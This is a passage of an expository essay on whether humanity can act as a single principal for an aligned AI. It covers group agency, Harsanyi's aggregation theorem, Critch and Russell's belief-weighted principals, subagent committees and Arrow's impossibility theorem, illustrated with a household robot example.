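It is easiest to believe that humanity acts as an agent when it succeeds at something. People say that humanity eradicated smallpox, and no smaller group seems large enough to deserve the credit. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958, the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped it up in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. National health ministries and the WHO's member states, which vote in an assembly, made the decisions. The WHO meets the conditions for group agency about as well as a company does, but most of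 the people it helped to vaccinate had no say in the plan.

A state acts through its officials because its constitution authorises them to act for it. It is harder to say that humanity acted through the WHO in the same way, because the WHO gets its authority from governments, some of which never asked their own people. Smallpox is also an easy case because hardly anyone wanted it to survive, so it is weak evidence of what humanity does when its members want different things.

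The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, involved conflicts of interest. Sandberg lists it among the mechanisms that sometimes achieve global change. In many ways it looks like a bargain between states. It restricts trade in the chemicals with non-members, and richer members pay into a fund that helps poorer ones comply. These terms gave each government its own reasons to join, so we can explain why they joined without attributing a goal to humanity.

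The bargain did, however, create a new way to make decisions. A two-thirds vote of the members can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind those who voted against them. This is the kind of procedure List and Pettit look for in a group agent, and every member state of the United Nations has joined the treaty. Of the cases here, the treaty comes closest to humanity acting as a unit, but its members are states, and it has authority over only a limited range of chemicals.

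An agreement to slow down AI development would be a harder test. Sandberg counts AI governance as part of what he calls technological stewardship, which means steering technology towards humanity's overall interest when other incentives point elsewhere. Suppose the leading AI companies and their governments publicly promised to slow down on condition that their rivals did the same. Everyone alive might benefit, but the promises would have the same form as those of Collins's two drivers, and each party's fear of falling behind would be enough to explain them. A standing body would be a better candidate for an agent if it could set limits and enforce them even against a company that had voted no. But its members would be companies and states, and it would leave out nearly everyone whose future it affected.

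### Has humanity been pursuing a goal all along?

Humanity might also have a goal that shows only over centuries. People who disagree about particulars often agree about something more abstract. Ana wants a green hallway and Ben wants a white one, but both want a pleasant home. At the highest level, perhaps almost everyone wants a world in which people flourish. Rulers with other aims influence history for a while, but power changes hands, and over time their effects may roughly cancel out. Humanity would then be an approximate "utopia-maximizer", which would explain why life has improved in so many ways. Proponents of this view offer it only as a sketch, and they allow that history may be too noisy for the description to be useful.

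The problem with the first step is that Ana and Ben agree only because "a pleasant home" leaves out what they disagree about. They still have to choose a colour for the hallway, and the abstract goal doesn't determine which. An AI that knew only that humanity wants people to flourish would have the same problem with almost every decision.

The improvement of life over time also has a simpler explanation, which is that people copy inventions that are useful to them and the benefits accumulate. Sandberg makes a similar point about markets, which can produce general prosperity even though no trader is aiming at it. An agent with a goal will usually look for another route when something blocks the first one, as someone who finds the kitchen locked goes to look for the key. Governments did something like this when they learned that the ozone layer was thinning, but that was a response to one problem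 by bodies that people had set up to deal with such problems.

Other critics of humanity's agency think that its history follows general laws, whatever individuals intend, just as the pressure of a gas doesn't depend on the path of each molecule. Sandberg replies that single ideas and meetings can change history. The outcome of the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, depended on who was there and on a fair amount of chance. This is a good answer to the claim that history is fixed in advance, but it gives less support to the claim that humanity is an agent, because it suggests that the people at the conference made the decisions.

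Some sceptics go further and deny that any single agent, such as an AI, could represent and enact the interests of a group whose interests conflict. They say game theory has already shown this, and allow exceptions only for cases like choosing which side of the road to drive on, where everybody gains from making the same choice. This is too strong, because most bargaining takes place between people whose interests partly conflict but who would all prefer some agreements to none. A mediator can help a divorcing couple reach such an agreement, and a company's board can serve shareholders who disagree. An agent can't give every member of such a group everything they want, so it needs some rule for choosing between conflicting interests.

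The sceptics also warn that if people believe an AI serves a divided group, whoever controls its design and training may end up controlling everyone else. That danger remains even if the game-theoretic claim is wrong.

### A will of humanity without an agent

We can talk about what humanity wants without claiming that humanity is an agent. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, argue that humanity should choose its own future and that the most powerful systems, from governments to AI, should therefore aim at "the will of humanity". They define this as the set of every individual's will, meaning each person's considered preferences over all possible futures. They did not limit the set to preferences that are coherent or that people reached together, because they thought it ethically dubious to exclude part of anyone's will from the start.

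They picture the result as a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. Each item describes a feature of a possible future, such as "Do not harm animals unnecessarily". The entry *w*ᵢⱼ is how well item *j* fits the will of person *i*. If *m*ⱼₖ is how well item *j* fits a possible state of the world *k*, then the sum of *w*ᵢⱼ × *m*ⱼₖ over all the items measures how well that state fits person *i*'s will.

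Nobody could ever fill in the whole table. If each person contributed one item, and it took ten seconds to find out how one person stood on one item, everyone on Earth working without a break would complete about 0.04% of the entries in a year and need more than thirty lifetimes to finish.

Even a complete table would give eight billion scores for each possible future, one per person. Konya and colleagues say that turning these scores into a single decision requires an aggregation function, and they take no firm position on which one is right. The choice of function matters more than their argument suggests, because two systems could start from the same table, combine the scores differently and bring about different futures. Whoever picked the function would then be choosing between those futures, though Konya and colleagues say that a system that aims at the will of humanity lets humanity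 choose its own future.

### Could humanity be partly an agent, or become one?

Agency may come in degrees. Collins says this of a group's abilities. In Collins's example, the people of East Germany were more able to bring down the Berlin Wall in 1989 than in 1969 if their efforts in 1989 would have succeeded under a wider range of circumstances. Sandberg sees the beginnings of agency in humanity's treaties, courts and shared norms, but doubts that humanity has full autonomy yet. The idea of degrees fits the cases quite well, since humanity looks more like an agent when it protects the ozone layer than when half of it is at war with the other half.

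If humanity acts as an agent only on some issues, it has goals only on those issues. An AI that served those goals would protect the ozone layer and keep smallpox from returning, but it would have no shared goal to guide it on most of what people argue about.

Humanity could also become more of an agent. Wringe points out that a group doesn't have to be an agent already to become one, or no group agent could ever have come into existence. Individuals can create one, for example by founding a company and agreeing on its rules. He sees no reason in principle why the world's population couldn't organise itself in a similar way, though he leaves open whether that would be good. Sandberg has a similar doubt about Nick Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a world order that can act as one agent. He warns that it might be very good at reducing risks and still be deeply vicious, like a totalitarian world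 state that keeps the peace.

Sandberg suggests that aligned AI might one day be part of an integrated humanity, or coordinate it. Novikov's *Humanity as an entity* (2022) makes the more radical proposal of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) that would contain all of humanity's contradictory desires and work out for itself what it wants. Where those desires conflict, it would consult its model of human values again to find out how people would want the conflict settled. Unlike coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal doesn't require in advance that the result be coherent. If two people were competing, one part of the system could support the first while another part supported the second.

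One reader found it hard to imagine a model better at judging how to combine values than at judging the values themselves. Novikov answered that a fixed rule for combining them would leave everyone stuck with its designers' first guess. People could also exploit a fixed rule, for example by making themselves care intensely about one issue to sway the AI. Novikov admits that the process isn't well defined. It needs some starting rule for resolving conflicts, and its outcome depends on how its builders designed it.

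This makes it hard to call such a system aligned with humanity. If the superintelligence is humanity in the form of an agent, it can't fail to be aligned, because it is only trying to do what it wants. Christiano's definition is useful because the operator's wishes exist independently of the AI, so the AI can get them wrong. Two teams could build Novikov's entity with different starting rules and get two entities with opposed goals, and each team could claim perfect alignment with humanity. To find out which was right, if either was, we would have to consult the people whose desires went into them.

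The flatmates' robot could do the same. It could announce that it now serves the household, define the household's will as the sum of everyone's utilities, and cook dinner every Saturday. Chloe could object that nobody had asked her whether that was what the household wanted, though she couldn't accuse the robot of disobeying the household as it had defined it.

An AI could instead help people to form a principal without taking their place. It might translate between them, suggest compromises, draft the rules of a new institution and then take instructions from it. A lawyer who draws up a company's founding documents can go on to work for the company in good faith, because the founders had to agree to the documents and the company can later ignore her advice or dismiss her. Similarly, an AI could be aligned with a principal it had helped to create if people were free to reject its drafts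 and the institution could adopt goals that the AI would not have chosen. Whether the institution counted as humanity would depend on how many people had a real say in setting it up.

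## If every person has a utility function, does the group have one?

Even if humanity has few goals of its own, an AI could try to construct some from the goals of individual people. An obvious method is to give each person a weight, multiply their utility by it, and add up the results. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi argued that a rational group has no other option.

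### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about choices between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. It has four premises.

- Each person maximises expected utility. People do this if their preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They can compare any two lotteries (completeness), their rankings never go round in a circle (transitivity), and no outcome is so good or bad that it outweighs every difference in probability (continuity). Finally, if they prefer one lottery to another, they still prefer it when someone mixes both with the same third lottery (independence).
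- The group maximises expected utility too.
- All the members assign the same probabilities to outcomes, and so does the group.
- The group satisfies a strong version of the unanimity condition. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If someone prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x, the group prefers x.

It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions:

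U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem proves that if a group has a utility function, and never overrules its members when they all agree, the function must take this form. It does not prove that groups have utility functions, because the second premise assumes it. Unlike Arrow's theorem, it concerns one fixed set of people with given preferences, so it doesn't require a rule that works for every possible set of preferences.

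### Why the utilities add up

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives the weighted sum from the assumption that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The flatmates' Saturday shows how this works. Ana, Ben and Chloe had utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for dinner; 6, 6 and 5 for laundry; and 2, 3 and 4 for the hallway.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each get as much expected utility from one lottery as from another. All three are indifferent between the lotteries, so the household must be indifferent too. The household's evaluation of a lottery can therefore depend only on its three members' expected utilities.

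Now suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose between dinner and the hallway. Ana's expected utility is 6, Ben's is 6 and Chloe's is 2, each halfway between that person's numbers for the two options. The household maximises expected utility too, so its number for the coin toss must also be halfway between its numbers for dinner and the hallway. With other odds, each number is an average weighted by those odds. The function that turns the three members' numbers into the household's number must preserve these averages, so it must be a weighted sum, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

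Unanimity also requires the weights to be positive. Switching from the coin toss to the laundry leaves Ana and Ben at 6 and raises Chloe from 2 to 5, so the household must prefer the laundry. It can do so only if Chloe's weight is above zero.

A nonlinear rule for combining people's utilities will sometimes pick one option when everyone prefers another. Suppose a robot values each outcome by the utility of whoever does worst, and maximises the expected value of that number. It can give Ana 10 and Chloe 0, give Chloe 10 and Ana 0, or give each of them 4. The robot prefers the third option to a coin toss between the other two, because someone ends up with 0 however the coin lands. But the toss gives each of them an expected utility of 5, so both would prefer the toss.

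*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a group nearly satisfies the unanimity condition, its utility function is close to a weighted sum of its members' utility functions.

Under Harsanyi's theorem, a group that meets his assumptions has no goals except a weighted combination of its members' goals. The household therefore can't prefer repainting the hallway to doing the laundry, because repainting ranks lower under any positive weights. List and Pettit's group agents can have other goals only because they violate one of Harsanyi's assumptions, as when premise-based voting leads to a decision that every member opposes.

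The theorem doesn't specify the weights. With equal weights dinner wins, but if Chloe's weight is twice as large as the others', laundry wins by 22 to 19. Doubling all of Chloe's numbers would have the same effect, so choosing the weights can't be separated from finding a common scale. Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, which *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes. He thought that someone judging impartially should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in society, and would then rank outcomes by average utility. *Measure of Morality* (2025) states the theorem with the further premise that some outcome exists for every possible combination of utility levels. Without such a premise, more than one set of weights may fit. For example, if Ana and Ben always wanted the same things, only their combined weight would matter.

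### Preferences with gaps

Real people often can't compare two options. Suppose Ben can't decide between a job abroad and staying near his elderly father. If he were indifferent, an extra £100 a year for the job abroad would make him choose it, but it doesn't. His preferences are incomplete, so no single utility function represents them. Incompleteness is also part of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' wider critique of alignment with preferences.

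Economists can represent someone like Ben by a set of utility functions, and say that he prefers x to y only if x has higher utility under every function in the set. According to *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extended aggregation to people with preferences like these. In their version, the group also has a set of utility functions, each a weighted combination of functions from its members' sets.

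So Harsanyi's result holds in a weaker form, but it is less useful to an AI that has to act. If Ben's set contains one function that favours the job and one that favours his father, the group's set may also contain conflicting functions. If it does, the group has no preference between the two options, and the AI would have to choose on some other basis.

### Tossing a coin for one ticket

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967) contains the best-known objection to the theorem. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the only ticket to a concert, each has a utility of 1 for getting it and 0 for missing out, and their weights are equal. The total is 1 whoever gets the ticket, so if they toss a coin for it, the expected total is also 1. According to the theorem, the household must therefore be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the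 ticket to Ana. Most people would say the toss is fairer, because it gives Ben a chance.

A household that strictly preferred the toss would break the independence axiom. It is indifferent between Ana getting the ticket and Ben getting it, so by independence it can replace "Ana gets it" with "Ben gets it" in any lottery without making the lottery better or worse. Doing this to the coin toss makes it certain that Ben gets the ticket, so the toss is no better than giving it to him. Changing the weights wouldn't make the toss preferable, because if Ana's weight were even slightly larger, the sum would favour giving her the ticket outright.

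Harsanyi replied in 1975 that we should follow "higher standards of rationality" when we act for society than in our private affairs. According to *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), the economist Amartya Sen, who had raised a similar objection, did not believe that a higher standard of rationality means following the independence axiom. The paper supports Sen's view and adds that Harsanyi's premise prevents society from being more risk-averse than its members.

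That restriction matters a lot if the group is humanity. Suppose each person cares only about their own survival. One policy is certain to kill a random 1% of people, and another has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Each person faces a 1% risk of death under both, so everyone is indifferent between them, and under Harsanyi's premises humanity must be indifferent too. Many people would want humanity to be more cautious about the second policy. Real people also care about their children and humanity's future, and their utilities would reflect this, but then the caution comes from individuals rather than from any concern that belongs to the group.

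A defender of the theorem can treat Diamond's case in the same way, by counting fair treatment as part of what each person gets. If losing a fair toss is less upsetting than being passed over, the loser's utility might be 0.2 instead of 0. The toss then has the higher total, 1.2. This works if Ana and Ben care about fairness. If neither does, and the toss is still right, the theorem can't account for the reason.

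To be fair in this way, the household must also remember that it has already tossed the coin. Before the toss, it prefers tossing to giving Ana the ticket. Once the coin has landed in her favour, the remaining options look the same as before, so a household that ignored the past would want to toss again and would never hand over the ticket. *On the fair division of a random object* (2019) traces the literature on the conflict between fair chances and fair results to Diamond's case. The conflict is less severe when the same decision recurs, since fair chances on many Saturdays will usually add up to roughly fair results.

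Bargaining theory offers another way to choose for Ana and Ben, but it may lead back to adding up their utilities. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) examines what a bargain should look like if the parties deal with risk rationally. Two quite weak conditions on the use of lotteries and standard conditions from bargaining theory lead to the relative utilitarian solution, which puts each person's utilities on a common range before adding them up.

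### When people expect different things

People disagree about what will happen as well as about what they want. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) showed that Harsanyi's result fails when people's beliefs differ, and proved a more general result.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half of it and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

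No fixed weights can produce that policy. A robot that gave Alice's utility less than a third of the total weight would give Bob the whole cake whatever its colour. Between one third and two thirds it would always split the cake, and above two thirds it would always give the whole cake to Alice. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of these options tie, but Critch and Russell prove that no way of breaking the ties gives both owners 27.

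Their theorem describes every Pareto-optimal policy, meaning every policy that nobody can improve for one principal without making it worse for another. It assumes that the principals choose the policy before the robot starts work. The robot must judge each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs. It must also multiply each principal's weight by the probability that he or she gave to what the robot has since observed:

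new weight of person i ∝ old weight of i × probability that i gave to the observations

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights of 0.5, and the cake turns out to be red. Alice gave this a probability of 0.9, so her weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Bob gave it 0.1, so his becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing both by their total of 0.5 gives new weights of 0.9 and 0.1. With these weights, giving Alice the whole cake is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it is worth 20.

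In the proof, the robot can choose between policies at random, so the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve for Alice and Bob form a convex shape, one without dents. Every point on the shape's outer edge maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. If we treat the weights as probabilities, the robot behaves as if someone had secretly tossed a weighted coin to decide whether it was in the world as Alice imagines it, with her goals, or in Bob's world, with his. A red cake is evidence for Alice's world, so the robot increases her weight using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, every observation would fit both worlds equally well and the weights would never change, which gives Harsanyi's fixed weights as a special case.

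If Alice and Bob started with equal weights, the same kind of disagreement came up ten times, and Alice was right every time, her weight would end up about 3.5 billion times his. An AI that served humanity in this way could end up ignoring people just because their predictions were wrong.

The cake bet also may not be as good as it looks. Alice and Bob both expect 27, but only one of them will get anything. Someone who thought red and green were equally likely would expect each of them to get 15, which is worse for both than splitting the cake. Alice and Bob agree because they hold beliefs that can't both be accurate, which economists call spurious unanimity. One response is to drop the unanimity condition when people disagree about the facts, and have the AI use its own probabilities. That would bring back fixed weights, but the AI would sometimes refuse a policy that all its principals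 want.

Critch and Russell also assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, people may change their minds when they learn what others think. The principals in the model have no control over the robot once it starts work, so Bob can't take back his consent when he sees a red cake. Critch and Russell acknowledge that real principals usually stay around.

If we accept their assumptions, though, the group doesn't act like one agent with fixed goals. The robot would favour Alice on some days and Bob on others, depending on the cake's colour, which neither of them cares about. A single utility function could still fit this behaviour, for example one that ranks "Alice has the cake and it is red" above "Alice has the cake and it is green", but nobody in the group has that goal.

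### Committees with vetoes

Some researchers no longer assume that a group must have one utility function, and ask what it could have instead. John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents* describes a two-member committee ordering a pizza, where either member can veto a change. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the first vetoes a swap from pepperoni to mushrooms and the second vetoes the reverse. The committee therefore keeps whichever topping it has, whereas an indifferent committee would be willing to swap either way.

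Such a committee never pays for a series of trades that leaves it back where it started, so nobody can exploit it in that way, yet no utility function describes its preferences. Wentworth showed that a committee with vetoes can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite set of options. He suggested that markets work like this, because traders accept only deals that leave them no worse off, and that human minds may too. His argument covers only choices without uncertainty, but he conjectured that it extends to uncertain outcomes.

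Four years later, Wentworth and a co-author argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that the original essay was wrong to say the committee has no reason to change. In their example, two friends, John and David, have the following utilities for pizzas.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. They can do better by signing a contract in advance under which each gives up his veto with some probability. If they set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, the only effect is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. Once neither can use his veto, the pair has a complete ranking with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy,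 mushroom and cheese.

The essay concludes that members with vetoes have an incentive to turn themselves into a single utility maximiser, though it does not claim to be fully rigorous. The contract depends on John and David agreeing about which pizzas people are likely to offer them. If they disagree, there may be no probabilities that suit them both, though they could make bets instead, as Alice and Bob did over the cake. Someone also has to draw up and enforce the contract, which is much harder to imagine for eight billion people than for two friends.

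### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit thinks we lack the right mathematics for agents composed of other agents, such as companies made up of departments. He wants a theory in which the whole and the parts are the same kind of mathematical object. It should allow a company to have different beliefs from its employees, and to have goals about them, such as making them more loyal. Ideally, it could also describe a whole that is kind to its parts. Kulveit compares the present situation to the study of conflict before game theory. He describes what a formalism should do, but doesn't offer one or prove any results.

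Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, prefers to speak of coalitions, an idea he introduced in *Coalitional agency*. One of his arguments resembles Diamond's. If Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities will either give all the cake to one of them or not care who gets it. Ngo thinks they would do better to agree on a procedure for making decisions, such as one person cutting the cake and the other choosing. He looks for procedures that give the members no reason to lie about what they want. He hypothesises that bargaining between rational agents would often lead to a mixture of prediction markets for forming beliefs, auctions for choosing plans and votes for settling values.

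Critics reply that two agents who bargain well will reach an outcome that neither can improve on without hurting the other. If the agents share beliefs, this means maximising a weighted sum of their utilities, perhaps with the weights chosen by a coin toss. Ngo answers that each agent could gain by misreporting their preferences, and that whoever lost the toss would want to back out. This seems right about most actual groups, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't address it because the theorem assumes that people's utilities are known. But Ngo's hypothesis is still informal, and he calls it vague and tentative. *Aligning what?*, an online overview, lists Ngo and Kulveit under the same line of research and estimates that five to ten people work on it full time.

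Ngo has since helped prove theorems about a narrower question, whether parts can all benefit from forming a whole. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which describes both what the agent expects and what it aims at. An agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome. The parts form the whole by pooling their distributions into one, and a part benefits if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own.

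If there are only two outcomes, two agents with different distributions can't both benefit from pooling them. Suppose one agent gives laundry a probability of 0.7 and dinner 0.3, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The pooled probability of laundry will fall between 0.6 and 0.7, and the first agent would rather have kept its 0.7. Averaging the probabilities directly never benefits every agent either, however many outcomes there are. Lee and colleagues compare averaging to picking one member at random as a dictator, which can badly hurt the rest.

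With three or more outcomes, multiplying the agents' probabilities together, each raised to the power of its owner's weight, sometimes benefits everyone. Suppose two agents both give laundry a probability of 0.90, but one gives dinner 0.07 and the hallway 0.03, while the other gives dinner 0.03 and the hallway 0.07. Pooling with equal weights raises laundry to about 0.908 and makes dinner and the hallway equally likely. Each agent's expected utility rises slightly, from −0.386 to −0.381, because they share a favourite and differ only about unlikely alternatives.

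Lee and colleagues prove that groups like this exist, but also that for some sets of agents no choice of weights works. Their definition of benefit suits neural networks better than people, because developers train networks to maximise this kind of logarithm. By this definition, a person who expects a flood would be better off if it came, even if they fear it.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses a version of Dennett's test that doesn't consider whether the members benefit. A group passes only if treating it as one agent also predicts what it would do if something changed. The paper proves that a common machine learning design passes. In this design, an actor chooses actions to get a high score from a critic, which tries to predict the real reward. Neither part aims at the real reward, but together they behave exactly like one agent that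 does, so a combination of agents can have a goal that none of its members has.

They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute, and the researchers then changed how much citizens valued pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They tested whether a model that treated each country as a single agent could predict the new pollution levels better than a forecast of no change.

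The single-agent model's error was 95.0% smaller than the simple forecast's when countries chose the level that maximised their citizens' total utility and charged people for the effect of their votes on others. It was 88.6% smaller when countries adopted the median citizen's preferred level, but 9.3% larger when they picked one citizen at random to decide.

The first result is not surprising, because the researchers gave countries utility functions of the same form as their citizens', and the sum of such functions has that form too. They present the simulation as a proof of concept. The random dictator is more interesting, because every possible dictator is an agent with a fixed goal, but the country is not, since its goal changes with each draw.

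## What do the impossibility theorems of social choice rule out?

Harsanyi's weighted sum requires a number for how much each person values each outcome. If an AI has only people's rankings of the options, it needs another kind of rule. Majority voting is the obvious choice, but it can fail even when every voter's ranking is consistent.

### A vote that goes round in a circle

Suppose that on another Saturday the flatmates rank the robot's three jobs like this.

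| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Dinner | Laundry | Hallway |
| Ben | Laundry | Hallway | Dinner |
| Chloe | Hallway | Dinner | Laundry |

Ana and Chloe prefer dinner to laundry, Ana and Ben prefer laundry to the hallway, and Ben and Chloe prefer the hallway to dinner. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, and no job is a Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Whichever job the robot does, two of the three flatmates would have preferred the same other job.

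The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They resemble the discursive dilemma that the hundred tenants faced.

The flatmates could vote on two jobs first and then put the winner against the third. The hallway wins if they start with dinner and laundry, dinner wins if they start with laundry and the hallway, and laundry wins if they start with the hallway and dinner. So whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the job.

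### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule for combining rankings could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
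- Unanimity: if everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks x and y depends only on how each member ranks x and y, and not on where they put any other option.
- No dictator: there is no person whose preference for one option over another always becomes the group's preference, whatever everyone else thinks.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions.

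One proof of this starts from unanimity. All three flatmates can settle any comparison by agreeing on it. The proof then shows that if a group of two or more people has this power, some smaller group within it has it too. Repeating this step leads to a single person who has the power alone.

Suppose Ana and Ben get their way whenever they agree, even against Chloe. In the table above they both prefer laundry to the hallway, so the household ranks laundry above the hallway. Wherever it then places dinner, one person overrules the other two. If dinner goes above the hallway, Ana overrules Ben and Chloe, who both prefer the hallway to dinner. If it doesn't, dinner must come below laundry, and Ben overrules Ana and Chloe, who both prefer dinner to laundry.

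Suppose Ana got dinner ranked above the hallway. Under independence, dinner must then rank above the hallway whenever she prefers dinner and the other two prefer the hallway, whatever anyone thinks about laundry.

Her power also extends to other comparisons. Suppose Ana ranks laundry first, dinner second and the hallway third, while Ben and Chloe both put dinner last. Everyone prefers laundry to dinner, so the household does too. The household also ranks dinner above the hallway because of Ana's power. It must therefore rank laundry above the hallway, even though we never specified how Ben and Chloe compare those two jobs. Ana decides that comparison as well, and similar arguments for the remaining pairs show that she is a dictator.

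The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every combination of rankings, so a rule that breaks one condition may still work well most of the time. For example, three people can rank three jobs without ties in 216 combinations. Majority voting produces a cycle in 12 of these and a sensible ranking in the other 204. With only two options, majority voting satisfies all five conditions. The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings.

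### Ways out and their price

The flatmates can avoid cycles if their preferences fit a certain pattern. Suppose they are choosing a temperature for the robot to maintain. Chloe likes 17 degrees best, Ana 19 and Ben 21, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite. Such preferences are called single-peaked because, as the temperature increases, each person's liking rises to one peak and then falls. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences over options arranged along the same line, majority voting always produces a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top, which here is Ana's 19 degrees.

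This works only if the options can be ordered along one line. In the Saturday cycle each job is somebody's last choice, so no job can go in the middle. A chatbot's answers can differ in length, tone, caution and political slant at once, and single-peakedness is much less likely with several dimensions.

Another way to avoid the impossibility results is to collect more than rankings. Amartya Sen showed that knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another is not enough unless we can also compare the strength of different people's preferences. Making those comparisons is a hard problem of its own.

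Grading requires less than that. Suppose Ana grades dinner excellent, laundry good and the hallway poor. Ben grades laundry excellent, the hallway fair and dinner poor, and Chloe grades the hallway good, dinner fair and laundry poor. These grades fit the rankings in the cycle, but laundry wins because its middle grade is good, while the middle grade for each of the other two jobs is fair. Ranking options by their middle grade satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions that allow for grades. Late in life Arrow acknowledged that his theorem had left out this possibility. But the flatmates have to mean roughly the same thing by "good". If Chloe is a harsh grader, the result depends on how she uses the words as well as on what she prefers.

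A group could also settle for a less consistent ranking, one that may treat A and B as tied, and B and C as tied, while placing A above C. Allan Gibbard showed that if Arrow's other conditions still hold, some set of people will get their way whenever they all agree, and each of them can veto any group preference they oppose. If everyone belongs to this set, nobody dominates, but every disagreement ends in a tie. A robot with such principals would be in the same position as the pizza committee with vetoes.

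Most voting methods give up independence instead. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the general lesson of the research that followed Arrow. The difficulty is that there are many ways to give it up. In one of the paper's examples, 23 voters rank three options.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
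|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Each of the three options wins under a different voting rule. The Borda rule gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked Pairs resolves the cycle of majorities by dropping the narrowest one, A's win over B, so B wins.

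Finally, the group can choose by lottery. In the flatmates' cycle, a robot could give each job a one-in-three chance. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) discusses maximal lotteries, which spread the chances over the options in a cycle but always pick a Condorcet winner if there is exactly one. Conitzer and colleagues think choosing at random might also be fair when people ask a chatbot a controversial question, since any single answer will leave something out. But two people who ask the same question may then get different answers, and nothing in people's preferences would explain the difference.

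### How often do majorities go round in circles?

Cycles seem to be rare in national elections. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used surveys of more than 424,000 people from 253 elections in 59 countries. Respondents had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the researchers converted these ratings into rankings to work out who would win every two-way contest.

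They found no cycle for first place in the 212 parliamentary elections and one in the 41 presidential elections (Peru in 2011). Even that one is doubtful, because about 74% of the new samples had no cycle when they redrew the Peruvian sample 10,000 times, and the cycle vanished when they weighted respondents to correct for under-represented voters. They list only two likely cases from earlier research, Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016. *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* also reports that samples from German, French and American election surveys rarely contain cycles.

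One or a few ideological conflicts probably shape most people's views of parties, so their preferences fall close enough to a single line to prevent most cycles.

This evidence may not carry over to AI. The surveys covered at most nine parties or candidates, whereas a language model can give an enormous number of answers to one question. In simulations, cycles become more common with more options and less orderly preferences. People's views on how an AI should treat abortion may follow the usual political lines, but there is less reason to expect this of their views on how it should comfort someone who is grieving.

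### Lying to a shared AI

Rules that give up independence often reward dishonesty. Suppose Chloe has a Saturday off and the robot can now also clean the windows. It uses a Borda count, which gives from four points for first place down to one for last. Ana and Ben rank dinner first, then laundry, the hallway and the windows. Chloe puts laundry first and dinner second, but otherwise agrees with them. Dinner wins by 11 points to 10.

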